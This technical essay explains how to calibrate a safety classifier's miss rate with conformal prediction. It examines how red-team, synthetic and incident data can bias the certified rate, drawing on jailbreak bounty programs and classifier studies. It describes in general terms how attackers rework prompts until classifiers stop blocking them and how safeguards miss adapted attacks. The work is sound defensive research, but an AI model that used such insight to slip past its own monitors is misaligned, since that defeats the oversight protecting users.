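# Calibrating a Safety Classifier's Miss Rate on Red-Team and Synthetic Harmful Examples

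## What does a certified miss rate promise, and what must be true of the examples behind it?

A safety classifier is a program that sorts the inputs to an AI system into harmful and harmless, so that the system can block the harmful ones or pass them to a person. Most safety classifiers score each input for how harmful it looks and flag every input that scores at or above a threshold the operator sets. Developers of language models use them to catch, for example, prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in text to hijack the model reading it) or requests for help with nuclear weapons.

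A classifier makes a false alarm when it flags a harmless input and a miss when it fails to flag a harmful one. The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of truly harmful inputs that it misses. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces misses but increases false alarms. The two errors are rarely equally serious. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, point out that a missed malicious request can expose the system to an attack, while a wrongly blocked benign one mostly makes the system less pleasant to use. It is therefore natural to set the miss rate first and accept whatever false-alarm rate results.

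If we collect harmful examples and choose a threshold that misses 5% of them, the classifier will miss slightly more than 5% of new ones on average. For example, a threshold that misses exactly 10 of 200 examples will miss, on average, about 5.5% of new ones. Conformal calibration corrects this small error. It belongs to conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turn the scores of any model, good or bad, into a guarantee without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. The result is a certified miss rate, which is an upper limit on the expected miss rate, valid under an assumption about where the examples came from.

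### The rule and its proof

The developer starts with a calibration set of n labelled harmful examples that the classifier was not trained on. The classifier scores each one. For a tolerable miss rate α, let k be α(n+1) rounded down to a whole number. The threshold is the k-th smallest score. Harmless examples are not used to set it.

With n = 199 and α = 5%, α(n+1) is exactly 10, so k = 10 and the threshold is the tenth-lowest harmful score. If that score is 0.31, the classifier flags everything that scores 0.31 or higher, and nine of the 199 calibration examples fall below the threshold.

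This works because, when the score of a new harmful input is ranked together with the n calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places. That claim assumes, for the moment, that no two scores are equal. It also assumes that the n+1 examples are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. (Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable examples need not be independent, so exchangeability is the weaker assumption.) The classifier misses the new input exactly when its score is below the k-th smallest calibration score, which happens exactly when the new score is among the k lowest of the n+1. The probability of a miss is therefore k/(n+1), which is at most α because k is rounded down. In the example, it is 10/200, or exactly 5%.

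Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a more general form of the same rule and shows that calibrating separately on each class of example controls the error rate within that class. This makes it possible to guarantee a miss rate rather than only an overall error rate.

Tied scores don't invalidate the bound, but they can make the classifier much less useful. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that repeated values can only lower the chance of a score falling strictly below a given place in the order. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to false alarms instead of misses, calibrating on 2,000 legitimate emails to cap false alarms at 1%. When they asked two general-purpose language models for a probability of phishing, one model used only 11 distinct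 values and the other only 10. For the model with 10, GPT-4o, the nearest valid threshold gave 0.1% false alarms but caught only 56% of bad emails, compared with 89% for a threshold tuned in the ordinary way. If the threshold for a cap on misses lands on a large block of equal scores, the classifier has to flag the whole block, including harmless inputs.

The guarantee also requires correct labels and a score function that stays fixed once calibration starts. If the developer retrains the classifier, the old threshold carries no guarantee. If calibration examples leaked into training, the classifier will probably score them higher than new ones, which pushes the threshold too high. The labels matter because the guarantee covers "harmful" as the labellers understood it.

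### An average over calibration sets

The 5% in the example is an average over both calibration sets and new inputs, because the proof treats both as random. If many developers each drew 199 harmful examples and set a threshold by the rule, their true miss rates would differ, and the guarantee would apply only to the mean. This matters to anyone who sets a threshold once and leaves it in place, because that threshold's true miss rate may be above 5%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee controls only mean coverage (one minus the error rate), and that the lower tail of the coverage distribution determines how often a calibration set turns out badly.

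If the scores are continuous and the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the true miss rate of a threshold set at the k-th smallest of n scores exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) gives the matching formula for coverage and credits it to Vovk. For the running example, the distribution is Beta(10, 190), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Roughly 46% of calibration sets produce a threshold whose true miss rate is above 5%, and about one in fifteen produce a threshold whose true miss rate is above 7.5%.

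A developer can instead ask for a stricter guarantee, that the threshold's true miss rate is below α with, say, 95% probability over the draw of the calibration set. Under Vovk's exact binomial condition, a developer with the same 199 examples must then lower the threshold from the tenth-lowest score to the fifth-lowest. This brings the expected miss rate down to 2.5% but adds a false alarm for every harmless input that scores between the two. Jawad and colleagues certify in this stricter sense. Their classifiers are language models that answer only "block" or "allow" and produce no score to threshold, so they certify the written instructions given to the model instead.

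Both kinds of guarantee need a minimum number of harmful examples. If α(n+1) is less than 1, then k is zero, and the only safe course is to flag everything. The smallest usable sets, with the threshold at the very lowest harmful score, are these:

| Miss rate to certify | Harmful examples needed for the guarantee on average | Harmful examples needed for 95% confidence in one threshold |
|---|---|---|
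| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are bare minimums. A threshold at the lowest of 19 scores depends entirely on one odd example, and may well be so low that the classifier flags half of all traffic.

### Warning systems for robots

The rule came into safety engineering through robotics. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) wanted to tune a warning system to miss at most a chosen share ε of dangerous situations, using very few dangerous examples because those are expensive to collect. Their guarantee is class-conditional, meaning that if a situation is unsafe, the system raises an alert with probability at least 1−ε. They claim that about 1/ε unsafe examples are enough, and suggest about 30 in practice for a 5% miss rate.

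They contrast this with standard statistical learning theory, which they say needs on the order of 1/ε² examples. The difference is real but smaller than that suggests. Their formula for the standard approach gives about 600 examples for a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence, even for a system that misses none of them, because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when error rates are close to zero. The exact binomial calculation gives 59, as in the table. A guarantee for a single threshold at that confidence therefore takes roughly three times as many examples as a guarantee that holds on average over thresholds.

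In the first of two sets of tests, Luo and colleagues used a system that had to warn a driver when another road user was about to come too close. They drew on two collections of recorded drives, one with 952 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore and the other with about 16,000 scenes from the car-service company Lyft. A situation counted as unsafe if the distance to another road user, weighted by the car's direction and speed, later fell below a cut-off. The unsafe examples were therefore near-approaches in ordinary driving, not crashes. With 50 to 70 of these examples for calibration, the miss rate was within one or two percentage points of the target, and the false-alarm rate on the Boston and Singapore data stayed well below 1%.

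The other test used a neural network to predict whether a robot gripper would manage to pick up and move an object. The unsafe examples were failed picks from a dataset of synthetic objects. With a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successes. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% of failures and raised false alarms on 4% of successes. When the researchers replaced the network's prediction with random noise, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. The guarantee on misses therefore holds even for a useless classifier, but a bad score leads to more false alarms.

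For both tests, the researchers pooled the data, then shuffled it and split it into calibration and test sets 100 times. Shuffling makes the two sets exchangeable, so the experiments are a good check of the arithmetic and of how many false alarms to expect. However, they could not have revealed a difference between the near-approaches in the recordings and the dangers a driver meets later.

Later work uses the same definition. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) sets an alert threshold so that the system misses at most a chosen fraction of the flight trajectories that became unsafe. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrates a drone's warning system on 25 unsafe trajectories. With that many examples, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%.

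Luo and colleagues also note that an average guarantee suits an individual driver better than a company with a large fleet. A driver will probably meet at most one collision in a lifetime, so a 5% chance of a missed warning is the figure that matters. The company can rely less on that average because its failures may be correlated. The operator of a safety classifier is much more like the company, since one threshold applies to every harmful input the system receives. If the calibration set was unlucky, the extra misses continue until somebody recalibrates.

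### Misses per harmful input and misses per input

A "5% risk" can mean that the classifier misses 5% of harmful inputs, which is the miss rate, or that 5% of all inputs are both harmful and missed. The second figure equals the miss rate multiplied by the share of inputs that are harmful, so it is small when harmful inputs are rare, even if the classifier misses all of them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier meant to detect the first group would miss every such message if it flagged nothing, yet its misses would be only 0.05% of all inputs, one-twentieth of a 1% budget.

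A working system shows the same effect less starkly. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a supervisor for AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model scores the risk of each step the agent proposes, and the supervisor carries out steps that score below a threshold and stops the others. The loss is 1 when the supervisor lets a harmful step through and 0 otherwise. Feng and colleagues calibrate the threshold so that the expected loss, averaged over all steps including the harmless ones, is at most α.

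On 1,075 held-out steps, the supervisor let through 26 harmful ones, or 2.42% of all steps, well within the 5% target. It stopped 108 steps (10.05%). If all 108 were harmful, the supervisor missed 26 of 134 harmful steps, a miss rate of 19%. If some were harmless, the miss rate was higher. On a separate benchmark, MobileRisk, the system caught 76.47% of risky cases, a miss rate of 23.5%.

This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' guarantee, which bounds executed harm per step under its own assumptions. That quantity is better for predicting how many harmful actions will occur per thousand steps. (They say α = 1% means that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, which is slightly off because it would make executed steps the denominator. Here that makes little difference, since the figure would be 2.7% rather than 2.4%.) But a reader who takes "2.42%" for the chance that a harmful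 step is executed is wrong by a factor of eight or more.

The choice of denominator also determines what calibration data is suitable. A guarantee per input needs a calibration set with the same proportion of harmful inputs as deployment, but the miss rate does not depend on that proportion. Luo and colleagues checked this by deleting safe examples from their driving data, and saw no qualitative change in performance. A developer can therefore calibrate a miss rate on only harmful examples, provided that they are representative of the harmful inputs in deployment.

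### Where the harmful examples come from

The textbook calibration set would be a random sample of the harmful inputs that real users send, but developers seldom have one. At a prevalence of 0.05%, they would have to label about 400,000 random messages to find 199 harmful ones, and at 0.01% about two million. Privacy concerns make it hard to read that many conversations, and some harmful material is secret. Before launch, there is no traffic to sample.

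Developers turn to curated examples, which come mainly from three sources. In red-teaming, people or programs try to produce inputs that the system handles badly. In synthetic generation, a language model writes harmful inputs, usually from a description or a few seed examples. Collected incidents are cases from real use, found through user reports, investigations or earlier filters.

A classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons drew on both red-teaming and synthetic prompts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed it with the US National Nuclear Security Administration after the agency's staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude. The agency could not release classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they generated hundreds of synthetic test prompts from examples that the agency supplied. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts,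 a miss rate of 5.2%, with no false alarms. That miss rate applies to the synthetic prompts, and the rate on real harmful conversations could be different. The test was not a conformal calibration, but a threshold calibrated on those prompts would have the same limitation.

To test how its models respond in sensitive conversations, OpenAI deliberately picks hard cases that are likely to bring out bad responses. It warns that the resulting "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". These tests measure a model's replies rather than a classifier's flags, but the selection works the same way.

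Let P be the distribution of harmful inputs in deployment, and Q the distribution of harmful examples in the calibration set. Source mismatch is any difference between P and Q that arises from how the developer obtained the examples. The operator cares about the miss rate under P, which is the probability that a harmful input drawn from P scores below the threshold. The rule controls this probability under Q. The proof connects the two probabilities at a single step, which requires that a new example be equally likely to take any rank among the calibration examples. That step holds if P and Q are the same and the draws are independent. Jawad and colleagues state the requirement as a formal assumption that the malicious calibration examples are independent draws from the distribution of malicious inputs for which they certify the risk. If P and Q differ, the step can fail, and the developer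 can't detect the failure from the calibration scores.

Adding more examples from the same source does not correct for differences between those examples and real harmful inputs. Suppose the threshold is set at 0.31, the tenth-lowest of 199 red-team scores, and 15% of real harmful inputs score below it. The certified miss rate is 5%, but the actual miss rate is 15%. With 19,999 red-team examples, the spread due to random sampling shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to about 0.15, but this only makes the miss rate on red-team examples more precise.

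## When can curated harmful examples stand in for real ones?

Red-team prompts can give a valid threshold even if they are not a random sample of harmful traffic. A random sample is safest, but different inputs also work if the classifier's scores for them have the same distribution as its scores for real harmful traffic. The weakest sufficient condition is that curated examples score at least as low as real ones near the threshold.

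If none of these holds, the certificate can be worthless. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026), which studies models whose settings change after calibration, gives an example where every calibration score is 0 and every later score is 1. For a safety classifier, the failure occurs with the scores reversed. If every red-team prompt scores 1 and every real harmful input scores 0, the threshold is 1 and the classifier misses every real harmful input, however low the certified miss rate.

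### From a random sample to a one-sided condition

If the calibration examples are a random sample of harmful traffic, P and Q are the same distribution and the ranking argument applies directly. Because this condition doesn't involve the classifier, a developer can use the same sample to calibrate one classifier today and a different one next year, as long as neither trained on it and the traffic has not changed.

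However, the rule uses only an input's score, not its text, so the guarantee holds whenever the scores are exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) states the guarantee this way. Correia and Louizos (2025) likewise say in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that any type of change in the data affects the guarantee only through the scores.

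Suppose the red team writes in English and the real attackers write in Portuguese. Their prompts have no text in common, so the total variation distance between P and Q (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event) is 1, its maximum. But if the classifier's scores have the same distribution on both sets of prompts, a threshold calibrated on the English prompts keeps its certified miss rate on the Portuguese ones.

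Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the coverage that conformal prediction loses when exchangeability fails. Their bound based on distances between the scores is never larger than their bound based on distances between the data, and it can be far smaller when the inputs have many features that the model ignores. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, use an even weaker distance, which compares only the shares of scores that fall within an interval. But a match in scores holds only for the classifier that produced them, so if the developer retrains it, the English and Portuguese prompts may no longer score alike.

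The certificate can stay valid even if real and curated harmful examples have different score distributions. F_P(t) is the share of real harmful inputs that score below t, and F_Q(t) is the share of curated examples that do. With threshold t, the true miss rate is F_P(t). If F_P(t) ≤ F_Q(t) wherever the threshold might fall, the true miss rate is at most F_Q(t) for every calibration set. The ordinary proof shows that the average of F_Q(t) over calibration sets is at most α, so the average true miss rate is also at most α. The certificate is then conservative, meaning that the classifier misses fewer harmful inputs than the developer was willing to accept but raises more false alarms.

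With 199 independent examples and α = 5%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, which lies between the 1st and 12th percentiles of Q in all but about 3 of 10,000 calibration sets. Scores above that range have almost no effect on the guarantee, so comparing the average scores of curated and real examples can be badly misleading.

Suppose red-team scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, with an average of 0.70. Of the real harmful inputs, 80% have scores spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, and the other 20% between 0.2 and 0.4. Their average is also 0.70, and most of them score higher than the typical red-team prompt. But the threshold that gives a 5% miss rate on the red-team prompts is about 0.52, which is above every score in the lower group, so the true miss rate is 20%.

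Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, use a one-sided argument of this kind to explain why conformal prediction often still reaches its target coverage when some labels are wrong. They calibrated an image classifier on one annotator's labels, about 5% of which were wrong, and tested it against the majority vote of about 50 annotators. Coverage was about 93%, above the 90% target, because the wrong labels spread out the scores and made the threshold more conservative. They also prove that for any label noise there is some score function for which coverage falls, so this robustness is not guaranteed.

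If the distribution of real harmful inputs differs at all from that of the curated examples, some kind of harmful input is more common in real traffic than in the calibration set. A classifier that gives its lowest scores to that kind of input will miss a larger share of real inputs than of curated ones. So a curated set can be conservative for a particular classifier, but not for every possible classifier.

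### Selected completely at random

The random-sample condition has a close equivalent in learning from positive and unlabelled data, where some positive examples are labelled and all other examples, positive or negative, are not. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database but were missing from it. The proteins already in the database were the labelled positives, and a general protein database supplied the unlabelled examples. They assumed that the labelled positives are "selected completely at random", meaning that every true positive is equally likely to be labelled, whatever its features.

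For a safety classifier, the positives are harmful inputs, and a harmful input is "labelled" if it reaches the calibration set. Let e(x) be the probability that a harmful input x gets there, and let c be the average of e(x) over all harmful inputs. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derive from Bayes' rule that

Q(x) = P(x) × e(x) / c.

If e(x) is constant, it equals c, and Q equals P. The conditions on scores translate too. Adding up this formula over all inputs that score below t gives

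F_Q(t) = F_P(t) × (average e among harmful inputs that score below t) / c.

Collected harmful inputs have the same score distribution as harmful inputs in general if the chance of collection is, on average, the same at every score, even if it varies with language or topic. The one-sided condition holds if harmful inputs with low scores are at least as likely to reach the calibration set as harmful inputs in general. This is hard to meet, because the people and filters that collect incidents will often miss the same harmful inputs that the classifier scores low.

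Two later papers, *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) and *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018), weakened the original assumption by letting the probability of selection depend on an example's features. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis give the example of medical records, which contain a diagnosis only if the patient went to a doctor, and whether patients go depends on the severity of their symptoms and their socio-economic status. Bekker and Davis also describe a special case called the probabilistic gap, in which positives that resemble negatives are less likely to be labeled, just as diseases with few symptoms are harder to diagnose.

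Suppose that 60% of harmful requests are blunt and 40% are veiled, and that 4% of the blunt ones but only 1% of the veiled ones reach the calibration set. Blunt requests then make up 86% of the calibration set. If the classifier misses 2% of blunt requests and 20% of veiled ones, its miss rate is 4.6% on the calibration set and 9.2% on real traffic.

A developer who knew e(x) could undo this by weighting each collected example by 1/e(x). But Bekker and colleagues point out that e(x) cannot be learned from the data if it can take any form, because an unlabeled input may be harmless, or it may be harmful but unlikely to be collected. They therefore assume that selection depends on only some of the features.

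This framework suits collected incidents best because they start out as real traffic. Red-teamers and language models can write prompts that no user would send. For those prompts e(x) has no meaning, but the conditions on scores still apply to them.

### The same rule for "harmful"

All of this assumes that "harmful" means the same thing in the calibration set and in deployment. Suppose the red team counts only explicit requests for instructions on making a weapon, and the classifier misses 5% of them. The operator's reviewers also count indirect requests, such as questions about how to buy the ingredients without attracting attention. If indirect requests make up a quarter of what the reviewers call harmful and the classifier misses 30% of them, the broader definition alone raises the miss rate from 5% to 11.25%.

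If the red team counts more as harmful than the reviewers do, calibration usually errs on the safe side by overestimating the miss rate, because the additional examples tend to be borderline and score low. The labels also have to apply to the same unit of text that the classifier scores. A conversation can be plainly harmful as a whole even if no single message in it is, so labels on whole conversations can't calibrate a classifier that scores one message at a time.

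Random labelling mistakes matter less than mistakes that consistently go in one direction. Einbinder and colleagues simulated a ten-class problem in which 5% of labels were wrong. When the mistakes were random, coverage rose from 90% to about 94%. When the mistakes turned the rarest classes into the most common one, coverage fell. The experiment measured coverage over all classes together, not a miss rate, but a reviewer who labels subtle harmful inputs as harmless makes a similar one-directional mistake. Those inputs never enter the calibration set, so the threshold ends up too high.

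### Families of similar examples

Curated examples tend to come in groups of similar examples. A red-teamer who finds a template that works will write variants of it, one long session yields many similar messages, and a language model can produce dozens of paraphrases from a single example. The hundreds of synthetic prompts used to test Anthropic's nuclear classifier were based on examples from a government agency, so they probably form such groups too.

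Members of a family tend to get similar scores, so they carry less information than the same number of independent examples. Survey statisticians measure this loss by the design effect, 1+(m−1)ρ, where m is the number of examples in each family and ρ is the correlation between whether one member of a family scores below the threshold and whether another does. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 200 prompts carry as much information as about 105 independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, it is 5.5, and the 200 prompts carry as much information as about 36. The true miss rate will then vary much more between calibration sets than the Beta distribution for independent examples implies.

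Families can also raise the average miss rate, because they break exchangeability. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) give the example of a study that samples classrooms and then several children in each. The task is to predict a test score for a child from a classroom outside the sample. Swapping that child with one in the sample would change the joint probability, because children in the sample have classmates there and the new child has none. A harmful input based on a template that the red team never found is in the same position as the new child.

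In an extreme case, 200 prompts consist of 10 templates with 20 variants each, and all variants of a template get the same score. For a 5% miss rate, the rule sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, which is the score of the lowest template. A new template is equally likely to rank in any of 11 positions among the 10 old ones, so it scores below all of them with probability 1/11. The expected miss rate is therefore 9.1%, above the certified 5%.

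This error has a limit if the families themselves are exchangeable with those in deployment. A result of Lee and colleagues implies that with K families of equal size and a target miss rate of α, the expected miss rate of the ordinary rule is at most α + (1−α)/(K+1). For 20 families and a target of 5%, the bound is 9.5%.

The family is a better unit of calibration. The simplest way to use it is to draw one member at random from each family and apply the rule to those, so n becomes the number of families. This restores exchangeability but discards most of the data. Two hundred prompts in 20 families leave only 20 examples, the threshold for a 5% miss rate drops to the lowest of the 20 scores, and a 1% miss rate requires at least 99 families.

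Lee and colleagues developed a method that keeps all the examples. It gives every family the same total weight and reserves an equal weight for the next, unseen family. When there are few families, that reserve uses up most of the permitted error. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, calculate that with K families and a permitted error of α, the method's target coverage is (1−α)/K above the nominal level. With 20 families of ten examples each and a 5% target miss rate, the effective target is 0.25%, which puts the threshold at the lowest of all 200 scores.

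Lee and colleagues compared these approaches in simulations with a target coverage of 80%. With ten groups for calibration, coverage was 76.6% when pooling the examples, 81.8% when using one example per group, and 85.5% with the weighted method. With 50 groups, all three were within 1.5 percentage points of the target. The remedy for clustering is therefore to collect more families, since more variants of the same templates help very little.

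Similarity among deployment inputs is less of a problem. Luo and colleagues suggest taking calibration snippets from different driving scenes. Each new snippet is then exchangeable with the calibration data, even if correlated with other new snippets from its own scene. Misses can still come in batches, because a template that gets past the classifier once will probably do so for everyone who copies it.

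Another limitation of calibration by family is that every family counts once. If one popular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) makes up a third of harmful traffic, the miss rate per family can be very different from the miss rate per input. Mallick and colleagues assume, for their extension of the method, that a group's size is unrelated to its contents. This assumption is doubtful for jailbreaks, which presumably become popular because they work.

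### What a developer can check without real cases

No test on curated data alone can establish any of the three conditions. Two operators could have the same classifier and the same red-team set but receive different real harmful inputs. The first operator's might have exactly the same distribution as the red-team prompts, while a fifth of the second operator's score far below all of the prompts. Any statistic computed from the prompts would be the same for both, so a test that passes the first operator must also pass the second. Splitting the set in half and comparing the halves doesn't help, because that only compares Q with itself.

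A classifier's scores on unlabelled traffic do not determine its miss rate either. Suppose that it flags 2% of all messages and that 0.05% of messages are harmful. The flagged messages could include all of the harmful ones or none of them, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) proposes a test that uses labelled positives and unlabelled data. The test trains a model to tell the two apart and treats the unlabelled examples that look most like labelled ones as positives too. It then checks whether the labelled examples could be a random draw from the combined set of positives. In the paper's experiments, the test detected various kinds of biased selection.

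This test has two weaknesses for safety classifiers. It requires knowing what share of the data is positive, and Elkan and Noto note that this share cannot be identified when the labelled cases come from a separate collection, as red-team prompts do. More seriously, harmful inputs that look nothing like the labelled ones never enter the combined set, so the test would overlook the inputs that the classifier is most likely to miss.

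Curated data can still show that a condition fails. If red-team prompts and synthetic prompts have different lower tails, at most one source can match real traffic. The operator's reviewers can relabel the curated examples to find prompts they don't consider harmful, but this won't reveal kinds of harm that the red team left out. A search for near-duplicates will find many of the families.

Instead of drawing a real sample, a developer might ask experts to rate how realistic each curated prompt is or to try to tell curated prompts from real ones. Realism ratings are useful for removing prompts that no user would send. But an expert who rates one prompt at a time is judging whether it could occur, and the miss rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs. All 200 prompts could be realistic, and the set could still contain no veiled requests.

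Indistinguishability tests compare whole distributions, but they can overlook small differences that greatly change the miss rate. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of curated prompts. If 10% of real harmful inputs are of a kind absent from the curated set, the classifier misses all of them, and the rest match the curated prompts, its true miss rate is 14.5%. An expert shown an equal mix of real and curated inputs could then classify at most 55% correctly on average, compared with 50% by guessing. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 780 judgments. With 100 judgments, the curated set would probably pass.

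Such a test also needs real harmful inputs for comparison. If these come from collected incidents, a pass shows only that the curated prompts resemble incidents somebody noticed. If they come from a random audit of live traffic, 780 judgments on separate inputs would require about 390 real harmful inputs, when 199 would have been enough for the developer to calibrate on directly.

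## In which direction does each source bias the miss rate?

How curated examples were produced often indicates which way they bias the miss rate, though we can't tell from the examples themselves whether they match real harmful traffic. A prompt that a red-teamer has reworked until it got past the current classifier will score low. A prompt that a language model wrote from a list of forbidden topics will probably score high. The certificate is conservative if low scores are more common in the calibration set than in real harmful traffic, and too optimistic if they are less common, because the true miss rate is then above the certified one.

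Anthropic has described how it built and tested a safety classifier with curated examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents its successor. The classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they check both the user's requests and the model's replies. Neither team used conformal calibration. They chose most thresholds by capping false alarms, largely on real users' conversations, and then measured how many red-team and synthetic attacks got through.

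### Red-team examples

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for an attack that would get the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. For most of the program, they could submit an attack, learn which answers had counted as successes, and try again. People who can retry like this keep changing a prompt until the classifier stops blocking it, so their final prompts should score lower than those of a user who asks once and gives up. A threshold calibrated on the final prompts would probably be conservative for ordinary misuse.

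The red-team miss rate would be much less conservative if the developer kept every attempt. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the red-team prompts. About 16% drew a detailed harmful answer from a model with no safety training, but only 0.5% did so from the model with its usual training and both classifiers. If every prompt that worked on the second model also worked on the first, the safeguards stopped about 97% of the prompts that worked on the first. A log of all attempts therefore consists mostly of failures, even when the red team is attacking the current classifier.

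The replay also revealed a labelling problem. Even the unprotected model gave no detailed harmful answer to some 84% of the prompts. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably because red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get around the safeguards. If a developer labels every red-team prompt as harmful, the certificate will be conservative, but only because the threshold drops to catch prompts that are no longer dangerous.

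Some ways of cleaning the data bias the miss rate in the opposite direction. Sharma and colleagues counted participants as active only if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. Both rules make sense for estimating effort, since some people use free access for other purposes. But a developer who filtered a calibration set this way would remove any red-teamer the classifier almost never caught, along with some of the lowest scores.

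Even the final prompts give a conservative miss rate only for attackers who are less skilled or less persistent than the red team. One version in the 2026 paper sends all traffic through a cheap classifier and passes whatever it flags to a better one. Participants in the bounty program found no single attack that got this version to answer all eight target questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the program did find such attacks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A calibration set drawn from the bounty program would have included none of these attacks.

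Red-team prompts also get easier when the classifier changes. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests, independently of each other, and a red team collects requests that the first one misses. The second misses only 10% of these, although it is no better overall. If real attackers adapt to the second classifier as the red team adapted to the first, a threshold calibrated on the old collection will be far too high.

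Real classifiers make many of the same mistakes, so the drop is usually smaller than this. The overlap depends on how they work. Cunningham and colleagues compared two classifiers made from separate language models with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the internal activity of the guarded model. The two language models' rankings of red-team exchanges agreed more with each other than the probe's ranking did with that of the better language model. Old examples will therefore probably lose more of their difficulty when a developer switches to a different kind of classifier than when the developer updates to a new one of the same kind.

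Sharma and colleagues replayed their red-team prompts against an improved classifier. Fewer attacks succeeded than against the original, but they warned that the results "may not be fully representative" because the red-teamers had not targeted the new system. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in classifier training. Splitting the data by person is a good precaution because it keeps one person's habits from appearing in both training and test data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. The exchanges were fixed in advance, so a live red team that could adapt to the probe would probably have succeeded more often.

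Well-known jailbreaks probably understate the miss rate more than any other red-team examples. Established attacks that work on models without classifiers were not among those that succeeded against the 2025 prototype. Developers know these attacks, and Sharma and colleagues used descriptions of known techniques to generate training data. In later testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two new classes of attack that got past the 2025 design. A collection of older jailbreaks would have contained few examples of either.

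Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for their low-compute first classifier so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. This is close to calibrating a miss rate on curated examples, though without a certificate. New red-teamers then found five serious attacks in 569,000 queries. That is a low rate, and the second classifier may have missed them, but the attacks show that a high catch rate on old examples does not rule out serious new attacks.

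### Synthetic examples

Sharma and colleagues generated most of their harmful training examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is forbidden and allowed. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote requests for each category on the list and answered them. Another model removed accidental refusals. The researchers then made more examples by rewording, translating and disguising these in ways meant to keep the meaning. Separately, they gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asked it for new ones.

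Synthetic generation favours clear-cut examples. A model asked for a request in a forbidden category will usually write one that plainly belongs there. Developers also have good reasons to remove doubtful cases. Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that generated attacks draw harmful answers from an unguarded model, and that supposedly harmless examples aren't close to the boundary. These checks make training data cleaner, but a classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary, so a calibration set without doubtful cases will show few misses.

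Suppose a threshold misses 2% of blatant requests and 30% of coded ones, which hide what the user wants. If real harmful traffic is 80% blatant and 20% coded, the miss rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. If the synthetic set is 95% blatant and 5% coded, its miss rate is 3.4%. The miss rate for each kind of request is the same in both, so the entire difference comes from the proportions, which in the synthetic set depend on what the developer asked the generator to write. If the developer had asked for 40% coded requests, the set's miss rate would have been 13.2% and the certificate would have been conservative.

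Even in the right proportions, synthetic calibration examples can make the miss rate look too low if they come from the same generator as the training data, because the classifier has already been trained on that model's style of coded request. Suppose the classifier misses 30% of the coded requests that people write but only 10% of those that the model writes. With the correct 80/20 mix, the miss rate on synthetic examples is 3.6%, less than half the true 7.6%. The developer could hold back some of the generated examples from training, as the rule requires, and still get 3.6%.

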